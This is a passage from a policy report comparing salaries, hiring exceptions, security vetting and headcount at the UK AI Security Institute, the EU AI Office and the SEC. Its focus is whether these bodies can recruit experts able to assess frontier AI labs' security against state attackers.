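At $1.33 to the pound, Level 7 pays about $193,000, or $222,000 with the pension contribution. The maximum at CAISSI is almost the same, at $197,200, or $227,000 with the pension contribution. Both are less than half of the $520,000 estimated earlier for a mid-level Anthropic engineer in the US, though labs probably pay less in London.

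### Which pension figure is right

The AI Security Institute's April 2026 advertisement, *Research Engineer, AISI*, offers a much better pension, with an employer contribution of £24,624 alongside a salary of £85,000. That is 28.97 percent of the full salary, including the allowance. At the same rate, the contribution on the base salary alone, then £42,495, would have been £12,311.

The lower figure is almost certainly correct. The institute's careers page and its more detailed advertisements all say the contribution applies to the base salary. ResumeGeni's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, a copy of an advertisement from March 2026, already says the same, so this was not a later change of policy.

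The April figure looks like a template error. The advertisement for the pay specialist uses identical wording and gives a contribution of £12,926, which is 28.97 percent of £44,620. That figure is correct because the job has no allowance. The April figure seems to come from applying the same formula to the lowest total salary on offer.

The error matters more at higher levels. At Level 7, the most senior specialist level, the contribution is £21,613, while the April method would give £42,007. The true contribution is just under 15 percent of total salary, which is about half the headline rate of 28.97 percent and about the same as the rate assumed earlier for US government jobs.

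### Hiring without open competition

The civil service must normally appoint people on merit after a "fair and open competition". The Civil Service Commission, which regulates this process, can exempt an appointment if the needs of the civil service justify it (Civil Service Commission, 2024). Its *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* lists ten kinds of exception, including temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills, and gives AI as the example of a field in which the civil service "simply struggles to recruit".

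The institute approached the Civil Service Commission in 2024 because the normal hiring process was too slow for the specialists it wanted. These specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which set up the institute, argued that the team's goal was urgent and that the rest of government did not have the skills.

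The commission responded by piloting "class approvals". Depending on a job's seniority, salary and length, a department may need the commission's permission for each person it appoints by exception. A class approval instead gives permission in advance for a type of job, and the institute can then choose who fills it. (A "bulk approval" is similar but covers a list of named people.)

The approvals come with several safeguards:

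- The commission sets the types of role and the method of recruitment, which must include technical and behavioral interviews.
- The pilot allowed only a small number of appointments. The commission raised the limit after the institute had improved its processes and reporting.
- The department regularly sends the commission details of each appointee. The Civil Service Commission (2025) publishes data on these appointments every six months, leaving out people whose names are confidential and people who never started.
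- Appointments at the level of director or above need the commission's approval in every case, and the commission publishes them.

The exceptions are time-limited. The 2024 advertisement offered a post of 12 to 24 months, described as "Temporary (not fair and open)". Another exception lets departments make some temporary staff permanent, but others would presumably have to win a permanent job in an open competition.

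The "not fair and open" exemption mainly frees the institute from the civil service's procedures. The institute still advertised the job, and its technical applicants generally face one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. It also recruits some people, including the research engineer in April, through ordinary open competition.

The Civil Service Commission presents the pilot as a success and has extended the approach to other organizations, but it designed the scheme itself, and the supporting comments come from the institute's own chief technology officer. Its account omits how many people the institute hired this way and whether anyone started within a week. Across government, the commission counted 4,498 appointments by exception in 2024–25, about 7 percent of all appointments, and class approvals are a rare subset of these.

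The institute got permission to use its own interviews and was hiring under the new arrangement within about two years of its launch. That was much faster than the US Department of Homeland Security, which spent seven years building CTMS.

### Nationality and vetting

The institute says it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff must meet the normal civil service rules, which favor British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and Europeans with settled status. But in April the institute advertised for a research engineer under the normal rules, with no visa sponsorship.

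Everyone must pass a criminal record check and the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, the government's basic check on identity and work history. The institute also has a "strong preference" for people who could pass a Counter-Terrorist Check. Some jobs require more. The institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, from July 2026, requires Security Check (SC) clearance. Another post, listed by IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, requires SC and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting (DV).

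According to the careers page, SC clearance usually requires at least two years' residence in the UK and DV clearance at least ten, but the July advertisement specifies five years for SC.

These rules affect model testers and security assessors very differently. An American engineer from a San Francisco lab could move to London and start testing models after the basic checks. To read the secret evidence on state attackers as an assessor, the same person would usually have to live in the UK for two to five years for SC and ten for DV. A temporary appointment of up to two years could end before they qualified for SC. The institute's openness to foreign talent therefore does little to help it hire assessors, and the realistic candidates are people who have lived in Britain for years.

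### Pay at GCHQ and the Alan Turing Institute

GCHQ and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) are the obvious places to find such people. In a 2025 letter to Parliament, DSIT described the NCSC as the national technical authority for cyber security, including AI, and said the institute builds on the NCSC's expertise.

GCHQ lists salaries in individual job advertisements rather than publishing a pay scale like the institute's, so it is hard to say how much more an experienced specialist would earn by moving. In evidence published by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee in 2011, Iain Lobban, then GCHQ's director, said the agency could not compete with technology companies' salaries and was losing internet specialists every month. That evidence is old, but competition for these skills has hardly eased since.

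The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, provides a more recent comparison. Its Offensive Security Unit develops and tests new AI-enabled methods of attack for the government. In June 2026 the institute advertised for engineers for the unit at £45,505 to £51,465, on two-year contracts. Applicants had to be eligible for DV and give details such as nationality at birth, because the unit's government partners can restrict who works there. The institute offered £70,179 to £85,000 for the unit's team leader, also on a two-year contract.

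| Post | Salary |
|---|---|
| Turing Institute, offensive security engineer | £45,505–£51,465 |
| UK AISI, Level 3 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| Turing Institute, offensive security team leader | £70,179–£85,000 |
| UK AISI, Level 4 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| UK AISI, Level 7 | £145,000 |

The lowest technical salary at UK AISI is 26 percent higher than the most a Turing engineer could earn. The comparison is inexact because the Turing posts ask only for a "working understanding" of offensive security and may attract people early in their careers, but the Turing unit's work is closer to an assessor's than most of what UK AISI does. The low Turing pay also shows that DV doesn't guarantee a high salary, at least at a research institute with its own pay scale.

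UK AISI could therefore recruit some offensive specialists without raising its pay. A Turing engineer who moved to Level 3 would gain at least £13,500 a year. Such hiring would help the institute, but it would take people away from other work for the government and would not increase the country's supply of experts.

### Headcount and budget

In August 2025 the institute had about 250 staff, some 90 of them technical. In July 2026 DSIT (2026) reported that the institute had over 100 technical staff, the latest official figure, and had tested more than 30 advanced models. The technical staff appears to have grown fairly slowly, by perhaps a dozen or so people.

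Money constrains the AI Security Institute less than it does CAISSI. The institute's *About* page gives its funding as £66 million a year. Paying 100 technical staff the full Level 7 salary with pension contributions would cost £16.7 million, about a quarter of that. The equivalent calculation for CAISSI's much smaller team came to more than half of its allocation.

The institute could also afford much higher salaries for a few staff. A team of 20 security assessors with total compensation of £300,000 each would cost £6 million a year, or 9 percent of its funding. Each package would be worth nearly twice a Level 7 package today. Ministers might find it hard to defend such salaries to other civil servants, but the main obstacle would be persuading the government to make an exception to its pay rules.

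### Arrivals and departures

The institute has recruited well from the labs. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes it as staffed by alumni of OpenAI and Google, and the institute says it also has senior researchers from Anthropic. It has also drawn some staff from the EU's AI Office. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector.

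Two of the institute's best-known recruits had led teams at OpenAI. Jade Leung, who led the governance team there, became chief technology officer, and Geoffrey Irving, who had also led teams at DeepMind, became chief scientist. Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he joined partly because he thought coordination on AI was important and had too few resources. That motive may lead someone to accept a large pay cut, but experts in state hacking may not share it.

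The institute has also hired from the intelligence world. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, replaced Oliver Ilott as head. His background may be more useful for security assessment than experience at an AI lab, because he would know which parts of GCHQ have the right experts.

Many of the people who built the institute have since left or stepped back:

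- Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create it, left the civil service in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).
- By November 2026 the careers page described Irving as the former chief scientist and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as a former research director.
- Leung gave up the full-time post of chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says she would stay on as vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, while also taking a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.
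- Beaumont's interim term has ended too. At the end of November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, signed as its directors.

The institute's leadership has changed a lot in three years, but this is weak evidence that labs are outbidding the government. Leung left for personal reasons, and an interim director is supposed to be temporary. There are no public figures on how many ordinary researchers and engineers leave each year or how many of them go to labs. Short appointments also make departures hard to interpret. The cyber researcher advertisement, for example, asked for a commitment of at least 24 months, so someone who leaves after two years may have done what they agreed to do.

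### What the institute says about retention

The advertisement for the pay and reward lead is the best public sign that the institute worries about keeping its staff. It describes pay, reward and retention as "top priorities" for the director and the chief technical officer. The person hired would work on the technical allowance, retention and individual pay cases for senior people, and help develop "non-standard reward approaches". One measure of success is "improved clarity and momentum" on senior pay and the allowance, which suggests that work on both had stalled.

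The institute already had an allowance that nearly doubles the base salary at Level 7, but it evidently thought this was not enough to keep staff, and it offered £44,620 for a job helping to improve retention. The advertisement doesn't show how serious the problem was. It gives no figures for departures, job advertisements tend to exaggerate the importance of the job, and an organization can work on retention before it has a serious problem.

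The institute can't offer shares, so it relies partly on benefits that other employers lack. It advertises access to frontier models before release, plenty of computing power, freedom from commercial pressure and influence on government policy. Access to unreleased models depends on the labs. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that both companies might not submit new models for testing, and that Anthropic had declined to do so twice in a month. If labs often refuse, the institute will lose some of its appeal to researchers who could see the same models by working at a lab.

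A security assessor would be in an even weaker position, because assessing a lab's security requires much more access than testing its models. Few experts would give up a lab's salary to inspect companies that can refuse them access.

### Staff who work on lab security

The UK AI Security Institute has no staff publicly assigned to judging labs' security. Its published research areas include whether AI can assist cyberattacks, whether safeguards prevent misuse and whether humans can keep control of AI systems, all of which concern the models and their effects. In October 2026 it listed eight openings, in areas such as chemical and biological risks, human influence and alignment, and none involved inspecting a lab. Some staff may judge labs' security in secret, particularly if they do it jointly with GCHQ.

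Two existing groups have some of the necessary skills. One is the institute's cyber researchers, who design hacking challenges for AI models and come from fields such as penetration testing and vulnerability research.

The security engineering team protects the institute's own systems. The AI Security Institute's *Principal Platform/ Product Security Engineer* describes duties that closely resemble what a lab must do to prevent theft. The engineer would encrypt model weights, limit access to them, keep logs that reveal tampering and isolate the chips that run the models. Someone who had built these defenses would be well placed to spot weak defenses at a lab. But the team exists to help researchers work safely, and its July advertisement says applicants need not be career security specialists and can learn on the job.

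## Contract grades and hiring at the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has advertised for specialists in model weight security to help supervise AI labs, which neither CAISI nor UK AISI has done. Someone with ten years' experience would start on a basic salary of about €60,400 a year, or €70,100 if they moved to Brussels from another country. Only EU citizens can apply, the first contract lasts one year, and nobody can stay on such contracts for more than six years.

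### The July 2026 call

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised about 40 contract agent posts for 2027, with applications closing on September 8. It covers technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, but doesn't give the number of posts for each. Paralegals are in function group III, and the other roles are in function group IV (FG IV), the highest.

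One of the ten kinds of technology specialist, the "AI Security Specialist", comes close to a security assessor. The skills listed for it include model weight security, security auditing, red-teaming (staging attacks to find weaknesses) and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is processing it. They also include research on AI-enabled hacking, so the Commission could fill these posts with model testers. If half of the 40 posts went to technologists, spread evenly over the ten kinds, the office would gain two security specialists. It might also hire an infrastructure specialist who knows AI chips and their supply chains.

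Technology specialists would mainly evaluate models and investigate possible breaches of the AI Act. An investigation could cover a lab's cybersecurity, because the Act requires it to be adequate.

The call doesn't ask for a security clearance, which keeps the posts open to people who have never worked for a government. But a recruit without one couldn't read secret evidence about state attackers. Most of that evidence belongs to national governments anyway, since the EU has no signals intelligence agency.

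Applicants had to fill in a form and register with EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office. When a post becomes vacant, the Commission searches the forms for the best matches and may invite those people to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Everyone it recruits must have passed the test, but passing doesn't guarantee an offer. Recruits must also know one EU language thoroughly and a second well enough to work in it. A standard test is poor evidence that someone could judge a data center's security, so the interviewers would need to know the subject well.

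The Commission reserved the right to postpone or stop the recruitment, depending on the EU's budgets for 2027 and for 2028–2034. The EU's governments and Parliament agreed on the 2027 budget in November, according to EUbusiness' *Council and Parliament reach agreement on 2027 EU Budget* (2026). A contract that starts in 2027 and runs for several years would depend mainly on the 2028–2034 budget.

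### How experience fixes the salary

EU bodies set a contract agent's starting grade by years of relevant experience. According to the European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025), an FG IV recruit with less than 5 years starts at grade 13, one with 5 to 17 years at grade 14, and one with 17 years or more at grade 16. A security specialist with 16 years of experience therefore starts on the same salary as one with 5.

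The newest pay table is in the Official Journal of the European Union's *2025 annual update of the remuneration and pensions* (2025) and applies from July 1, 2025. Grade 14 starts at €5,034.18 a month. People who move to Belgium for the job usually also get an expatriation allowance of 16 percent:

- Basic salary: €5,034.18 × 12 = €60,410 a year.
- With the allowance: €60,410 × 1.16 = €70,076 a year.

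Staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax, at rates from 8 to 45 percent of taxable salary, plus a 6 percent "solidarity levy" and pension and insurance contributions. AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, publishes take-home pay for its staff in Frankfurt, where salaries are 2.7 percent higher than in Brussels to reflect the cost of living. It lists €4,877.73 a month for grade 14 with the allowance. Dividing by 1.027 gives €4,749 a month in Brussels, or about €57,000 a year.

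The table applies the same method to other grades, including those of temporary agents, who are better-paid fixed-term staff with grades starting with "AD". The take-home figures for grade 16 are estimates based on temporary agents with almost the same salary.

| Starting grade | Basic salary | Salary with expatriation allowance | Take-home pay without allowance | Take-home pay with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
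| Contract agent, grade 13 | €53,400 | €62,000 | €45,100 | €50,600 |
| Contract agent, grade 14 | €60,400 | €70,100 | €47,300 | €57,000 |
| Contract agent, grade 16 | €77,300 | €89,700 | about €59,200 | about €71,600 |
| Temporary agent, AD5 | €73,800 | €85,600 | €56,800 | €68,600 |
| Temporary agent, AD7 | €94,500 | €109,600 | €70,700 | €85,800 |

Someone in London would need a salary of roughly £68,000 to take home €57,000 before any pension contributions, at about €1.14 to the pound. That salary is within the range UK AISI offers at its lowest technical level, though a specialist with ten years' experience could expect to be hired at a higher level.

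Family allowances can raise take-home pay more than experience does. Fusion for Energy, the EU body that manages Europe's share of an international fusion reactor, gives pay examples in *Remuneration* (2025). These imply that having one child adds about €13,000 a year to the take-home pay of a grade 13 expatriate in Brussels, while having enough experience for grade 14 adds about €6,400.

Pay rises slowly after that. Staff move up one step every two years, so a grade 14 agent in the fifth and sixth years earns only 4 percent more than at the start, apart from the general yearly update. According to the *2025 Annual update* from Union Syndicale, an EU staff union, the yearly update follows living costs in Belgium and Luxembourg and the purchasing power of national civil servants in ten member states, so it does not take AI companies' pay into account.

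The 2026 salary update was due at the end of the year. In July Union Syndicale (2026) expected a rise of more than 3 percent, backdated to July 1. A 3 percent rise would bring the basic salary at grade 14 to about €62,200. But staff pension contributions rose on July 1, from 13.1 to 14.1 percent of basic salary. A one-point increase in contributions in 2025 cost staff an average of 0.7 percent of their net pay.

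The EU pays about two-thirds of the cost of staff pensions, or 26.2 percent of basic salary under the 2025 rates. This adds €15,800 at grade 14 and brings total compensation for an expatriate to about €85,900. At $1.18 to the euro, that is $101,000, roughly a fifth of the $520,000 estimated earlier for a mid-level Anthropic engineer. However, an EU pension normally requires ten years of service, and a contract agent must leave after six. Those who go elsewhere generally have to transfer the pension rights they have built up to another scheme.

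### Better-paid posts for temporary agents

The Commission can pay an outsider more by hiring them as a temporary agent. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2025) advertised for a team leader at the AI Office at grades AD5 to AD12, with pay starting at €73,800 a year for AD5 and €175,200 for AD12. The post was for a lawyer, but the rules on grades are not specific to lawyers.

Outsiders cannot start at the top of that range. They normally start at AD5, but the Commission can offer AD6 or AD7 based on the person's experience, the needs of the job or conditions in the labor market, and AD8 "under very exceptional circumstances". AD8 starts at €106,900, or €124,000 with the expatriation allowance. The Commission can recruit an outsider only if no existing EU official or person who has passed an EU recruitment competition suits the post.

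Temporary agents get a first contract of one to three years and one extension of up to two years. Their longer first contract could matter to someone who would have to leave a permanent job and move to Belgium.

An experienced security assessor has a good case for being hired at grade AD7, since the Commission can take the labor market into account. At that grade they would earn 56 percent more than at contract grade 14. The July call offers only contract posts, so the Commission is recruiting its specialists in model-weight security on the lower-paid contracts.

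### Senior posts that stayed vacant

The AI Office had no permanent head of its safety unit for about a year and a half, and no lead scientific adviser for more than two years. The Commission launched the office at the end of May 2024. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) reported in June that both posts were vacant and that announcements were unlikely before the summer.

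Matthieu Delescluse became head of the safety unit in December 2025, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). He had two decades of experience in digital policy. The Commission filled the adviser's post seven months later, naming Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer science professor, on July 31, 2026. His appointment came two days before the office gained its enforcement powers, 26 months after the office's launch and about 19 months after the deadline for applications.

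Low pay probably did not cause the second delay. The adviser's post was at grade AD13, where the basic salary starts at about €198,300, more than three times that of a grade 14 contract agent. The expatriation allowance and pension contributions bring total compensation to about €282,000, or $333,000, while CAISSI's ordinary pay ceiling is worth $227,000.

The Commission's choice of procedure probably delayed the hire further. It first looked for an adviser among its own staff, as the title of MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* indicates. Petropoulos and Reddel objected in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that few officials would have the credentials and that the office would struggle to attract other scientists without a well-qualified adviser. The Commission then opened the post to outsiders, but Euronews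 (2025) found it still empty in May 2025, while the office was finishing the Code of Practice that labs would follow.

Abate is known for work on the safety, verification and control of AI systems, and Delescluse for policy. Both backgrounds suit the office's general work, but neither leader is known as an expert on foreign intelligence services. They would have to rely on specialists to judge both a lab's claims about state attackers and the applicants for those specialist jobs.

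### How many people supervise the labs

Staff counts for 2026 range from 36 to more than 140, mainly because they cover different groups:

- The whole AI Office has more than 140 staff, according to an answer to Parliament by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, which is reported by Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. About half of them work on other things, such as robotics and support for European AI companies.
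- The two units that enforce the AI Act have 71 between them, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. One deals with regulation and compliance and the other with AI safety.
- The safety unit, which supervises the most capable models, has about 40. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put it at 36 in July, while Virkkunen had said "over 40". The New York Times gave about 40 in September, as Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, notes.

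The difference between 36 and 40 could come from a few departures or from how trainees and experts on loan from national governments were counted. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the office was expanding by 38 people. These are probably the contract agents from the July call, who wouldn't start until 2027.

The office has grown more slowly than planned. In May 2024 the Commission wanted 140 staff and still had to recruit about 80 of them, according to Euronews (2024). By autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 and intended to add 35 by the end of the year, which would have made about 160. Virkkunen's figure suggests it was still well short of 160 several months later.

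On May 18, 2026, five members of the European Parliament from several political groups warned the Commission in a letter that the office's resources didn't seem to match the scale and complexity of its tasks. They included Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead member on AI, and Axel Voss, a German conservative who had argued in December 2024 that the two enforcement units needed at least 200 people.

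Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts made the same demand in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). If the Commission fills all 40 new posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. They would need another 49 to reach 160, and more if the target excludes staff who work on other parts of the AI Act.

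The six-year limit will make that harder. The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and any of them on contracts like those in the July call will have to leave by about 2030 unless they find another kind of post. The office would lose some of its most experienced staff around the time the think tanks want it to reach 160.

Headcount is also a poor measure of whether the office can judge a lab's security. Hiring three or four people with experience of attacks by states would improve its ability to do this more than hiring thirty more lawyers and model testers.

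### Pay, delays, nationality and location

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes low pay, slow procedures, nationality rules and the office's location as obstacles to recruitment. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but don't compete with what AI experts earn. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales.

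Hiring also takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said some applicants had taken other jobs while they waited. People who applied to the July call by September 8 could wait until well into 2027 for a post to become vacant, and the best security specialists are unlikely to stay available that long for a one-year contract.

The citizenship rule excludes some of the most suitable people. Few former employees of the NSA or GCHQ are EU citizens, and most security engineers at American labs probably aren't either. France, Germany and the Netherlands have capable cyber agencies, so eligible experts exist, but the office has to compete for them with their own governments. EU staff rules allow exceptions to the citizenship requirement, but the July call doesn't mention any.

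The Commission also wants a mix of nationalities among its staff. Its 2025 advertisement for a team leader strongly encouraged applications from 15 underrepresented countries, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, but said no post was reserved for any nationality. Baneth thought the pressure to balance nationalities was political and implicit. It should affect the hiring of security specialists less than the citizenship rule does, because the Commission has too few qualified candidates to be selective about nationality.

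The office's location in Brussels is another drawback. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said that Europe's AI experts tend to move to the United States or to cities such as London, Paris and Amsterdam. A security specialist in Brussels would also have few other AI employers to move to. But many people there work on European policy, and NATO has its headquarters in the city, so Brussels may suit a cyber expert from a national government better than an AI researcher.

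UK AISI has recruited faster than the AI Office, but the two differ in too many ways to tell which obstacle matters most. UK AISI pays more, accepts almost any nationality for many technical jobs, hires with fewer formalities and is in London. It also started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. At least two people left the AI Office for UK AISI in 2025, according to their public LinkedIn posts. Friederike Grosse-Holz moved from UK AISI to the AI Office, whose safety unit also attracted Simon Möller from Google and Jan Brauner, who had worked at Oxford and RAND. These moves are too few to show a trend, but they show that the office can lose staff to another government as well as to the labs.

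Slow hiring may harm the office as a whole as much as low pay does, since the office has attracted good researchers at its present salaries. But pay is probably the bigger problem for recruiting experienced security assessors. Many of them could work for a contractor or a bank without moving to Brussels, and the contract scale pays someone with 16 years' experience no more than someone with five. Faster hiring would be the easiest improvement, because the Commission could search for security specialists first and use temporary posts at AD7 or AD8 without changing the pay scale.

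### Help from outside the office

Virkkunen's answer to Parliament is the Commission's main public defense of its capacity. Piotr Müller, a Polish member, had asked whether the EU had the technical ability to enforce its rules after the release of details about Anthropic's Mythos model. She said most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". The department that includes the AI Office also gets support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and from its own cybersecurity unit.

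This is encouraging but vague, because someone with a cybersecurity background may have no experience with state attackers. ENISA mostly advises governments and companies and coordinates between national agencies, so it can supply general expertise more easily than knowledge of secret operations.

The Commission also appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026, for renewable two-year terms. The panel can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, and the office can appoint panel members to evaluate models. According to the Commission, the members' expertise includes "provider cybersecurity", meaning the labs' own security. Thirteen members are from outside the EU, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the American policy researcher Miles Brundage, so the panel gives the office access to people it couldn't normally employ.

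But most panel members work in universities, and the office can't expect them to spend months inspecting data centers alongside their other jobs. Lab security is also one of at least seven subjects the panel covers. On October 9, it held a special meeting about three urgent subjects other than theft by a foreign state: incidents in which developers lost control of models, ways to monitor models, and AI that improves itself.

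Outside contractors are the more practical way to fill the gap. The Commission can hire a firm for an evaluation at market rates, without fitting the firm's staff into grade 14 or requiring them to be EU citizens. It already uses external evaluators for models. The Next Web reports that these evaluators and the AI Office struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos, in the months before August 2026. The Commission can now demand access by law.

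A contractor that knows the labs' systems well may have worked for them recently, which would count against its independence. A European contractor may have no better access to secret intelligence than the office does. The Commission would still need at least a few security experts of its own to choose the contractor, decide what it should examine and notice if it missed a way for attackers to reach the model weights.

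## US financial regulators that pay above the civil-service scale

Banks and investment firms can pay more than the agencies that supervise them, so Congress has let those agencies set their own salaries. The best-documented case is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which raised its salaries in May 2002. Fewer staff left afterwards, but departures had already dropped sharply before the raise, and two years later the SEC still had hundreds of vacancies.

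### How Congress changed the pay rules

Congress loosened the rules for bank regulators first, after hundreds of savings banks failed in the 1980s. The Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989 let the main bank regulators pay more than the General Schedule allows. Congress also told certain regulators to keep their pay and benefits comparable with one another's (GAO, *Agencies Have Implemented Key Performance Management Practices, but Opportunities for Improvement Exist*, 2007). Otherwise they might have bid against each other for the same examiners.

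The SEC stayed on the General Schedule for another 13 years. By 2002 the bank regulators were paying up to 40 percent more for similar work, according to the SEC's *Pay Parity Implementation*. A second-year lawyer could earn at most $72,000 at the SEC but up to $97,800 at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits.

The SEC had already tried most of the smaller remedies. In 1992 it began paying experienced lawyers and accountants about 10 percent extra, but they could not also receive the locality raises that other civil servants got from 1994, so their advantage disappeared. It gave retention allowances to more than 120 people, but 20 recipients left between 1999 and 2001. It never tried critical position pay, which is one way CAISSI could pay more today. The government approved this pay so rarely that officials called it the "Nobel Laureate" provision.

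Congress gave the SEC its own pay authority in January 2002 through the *Investor and Capital Markets Fee Relief Act*. The SEC can now set salaries without following the government's rules on job classification and General Schedule pay, according to PolicyRisk's *§4802 Securities and Exchange Commission*. The SEC's pay plan raised pay by at least 8 percent in Washington and 11 percent in New York, with more for experienced lawyers, accountants and examiners. It also replaced automatic raises with merit-based ones.

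Each of these regulators has its own scale, so they have no common pay ceiling. In April 2004 the SEC's chairman, William Donaldson, said that a senior accountant with 20 to 25 years' experience could earn more than $186,000 (Government Executive, *Chairman says filling vacant SEC jobs has been difficult*, 2004). The General Schedule ceiling was then $136,900, so the SEC could pay about 36 percent more. Paying 36 percent above today's ceiling of $197,200 would put the top salary for senior specialists at about $268,000. The bank regulators may pay somewhat more, because the SEC deliberately set its 2002 scale toward the lower end of theirs.

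### How fees fund the regulators

Most bank regulators fund themselves by charging the banks they supervise or insure, and can spend the money without Congress approving a yearly budget. The SEC also collects fees on share registrations, share sales and mergers, but can spend only what Congress appropriates.

This difference delayed the raise. The SEC expected to collect $1.33 billion in fees in fiscal 2003 and asked for $76 million to pay for the new salaries, but the administration left the money out of its budget request. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Securities Fees and SEC Pay Parity*, many in Congress were more interested in lowering the fees, because supporters of a cut saw any fees beyond the SEC's budget as an unwarranted tax on capital. The law that allowed the higher salaries also lowered the fees.

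The SEC started the new pay scale in May 2002, using $24.8 million left over from the previous year. The telecoms company WorldCom then went bankrupt, seven months after the energy company Enron, and Congress increased the SEC's funding. In February 2003 it gave the agency $716 million, 45 percent more than the year before, and told it to fund the new salaries in full, according to GAO's *Review of Fiscal Year 2003 and 2004 Budget Allocations* (2004).

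### Departures after the raise

Turnover, the share of staff who leave in a year, was lower after 2002 than in the late 1990s:

| Fiscal year | SEC turnover | Pay at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 13.7% | General Schedule |
| 2000 | 13.8% | General Schedule |
| 2001 | 8.5% | General Schedule, with extra pay for some staff from March |
| 2003 | 1.5% | New scale |
| 2004 | 6.3% | New scale |
| 2005 | 7.5% | New scale |

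The figures up to 2001 come from the SEC's pay plan, the 2003 figure comes from Donaldson, and the last two come from *A Few Highlights of the SEC's 2005 Annual Report* (2005).

The biggest reliable drop in turnover, of more than five percentage points, came in fiscal 2001, before the new scale existed. The SEC credited part of it to the extra pay that some staff began to receive that March. But technology shares had also crashed, and law firms and banks were less eager to hire. Donaldson's 1.5 percent looks too low beside the later figures and may rest on a narrower definition. If that figure is excluded, turnover fell by only one point between 2001 and 2005. The raise may have kept turnover from climbing back to 14 percent as the economy recovered, but these figures aren't enough to separate its effect from that of the job market.

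Surveys give better evidence that pay mattered to staff. In 2001 GAO surveyed current and former SEC lawyers, accountants and examiners, and an overwhelming majority gave pay as the main reason for leaving. GAO repeated much of the survey in 2004 and got 388 usable responses from a sample of 531. Its *Securities and Exchange Commission Human Capital Survey* (2004) found that staff were significantly happier with their pay but less happy with their supervisors and with how the SEC judged their performance. GAO had no comparison agency, and the 2004 survey missed people who had already quit over pay.

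Departures stayed low for most of the next two decades. GAO's *Recent Workforce Reductions and Other Personnel Management Changes* (2026) reports that an average of 2.4 percent of non-supervisory staff in the SEC's main divisions resigned each year from fiscal 2013 to 2024, compared with 7.3 percent of senior officers. There are only about 100 senior officers, and some probably left because a new chairman had arrived, but they also have the best outside offers. An agency can therefore have a low overall quit rate and still struggle to keep its leading experts.

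Higher pay did not protect the SEC from the job cuts of 2025. It lost 871 people that fiscal year, about 18 percent of its workforce, and 599 of them took government offers to leave voluntarily. GAO interviewed 61 employees, and 33 said that those leaving had unique knowledge or specialist expertise. One said that the SEC had many "single points of failure", and a team of 20 security assessors would have even more.

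### Vacancies and staff quality

The SEC had 280 vacancies in September 2001 and 782 in September 2003, more than a year after the raise. Congress had paid for 842 new posts, so the increase doesn't show that the raise deterred applicants. By March 2004 the SEC had filled 328 of the 782 vacancies. Its regional offices filled 210 of 294 posts, while the division that reviews companies' accounts filled 56 of 193.

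The SEC had the most difficulty hiring accountants. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed in response to the scandals, gave the SEC more work. It also imposed new accounting duties on public companies, which then needed more accountants, and created a board to oversee auditors, which hired accountants too. The SEC could not spend $120 million of its 2003 budget, partly because the money had arrived late. A law passed in July 2003 let it hire accountants, examiners and economists without the normal competitive process. Officials said this made hiring faster, but three divisions still found accountants very hard to hire.

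AI legislation could have the same effect. If Congress requires outside audits of frontier labs, as the Great American AI Act would, labs and private auditors will need more security specialists just as the government starts to recruit its own.

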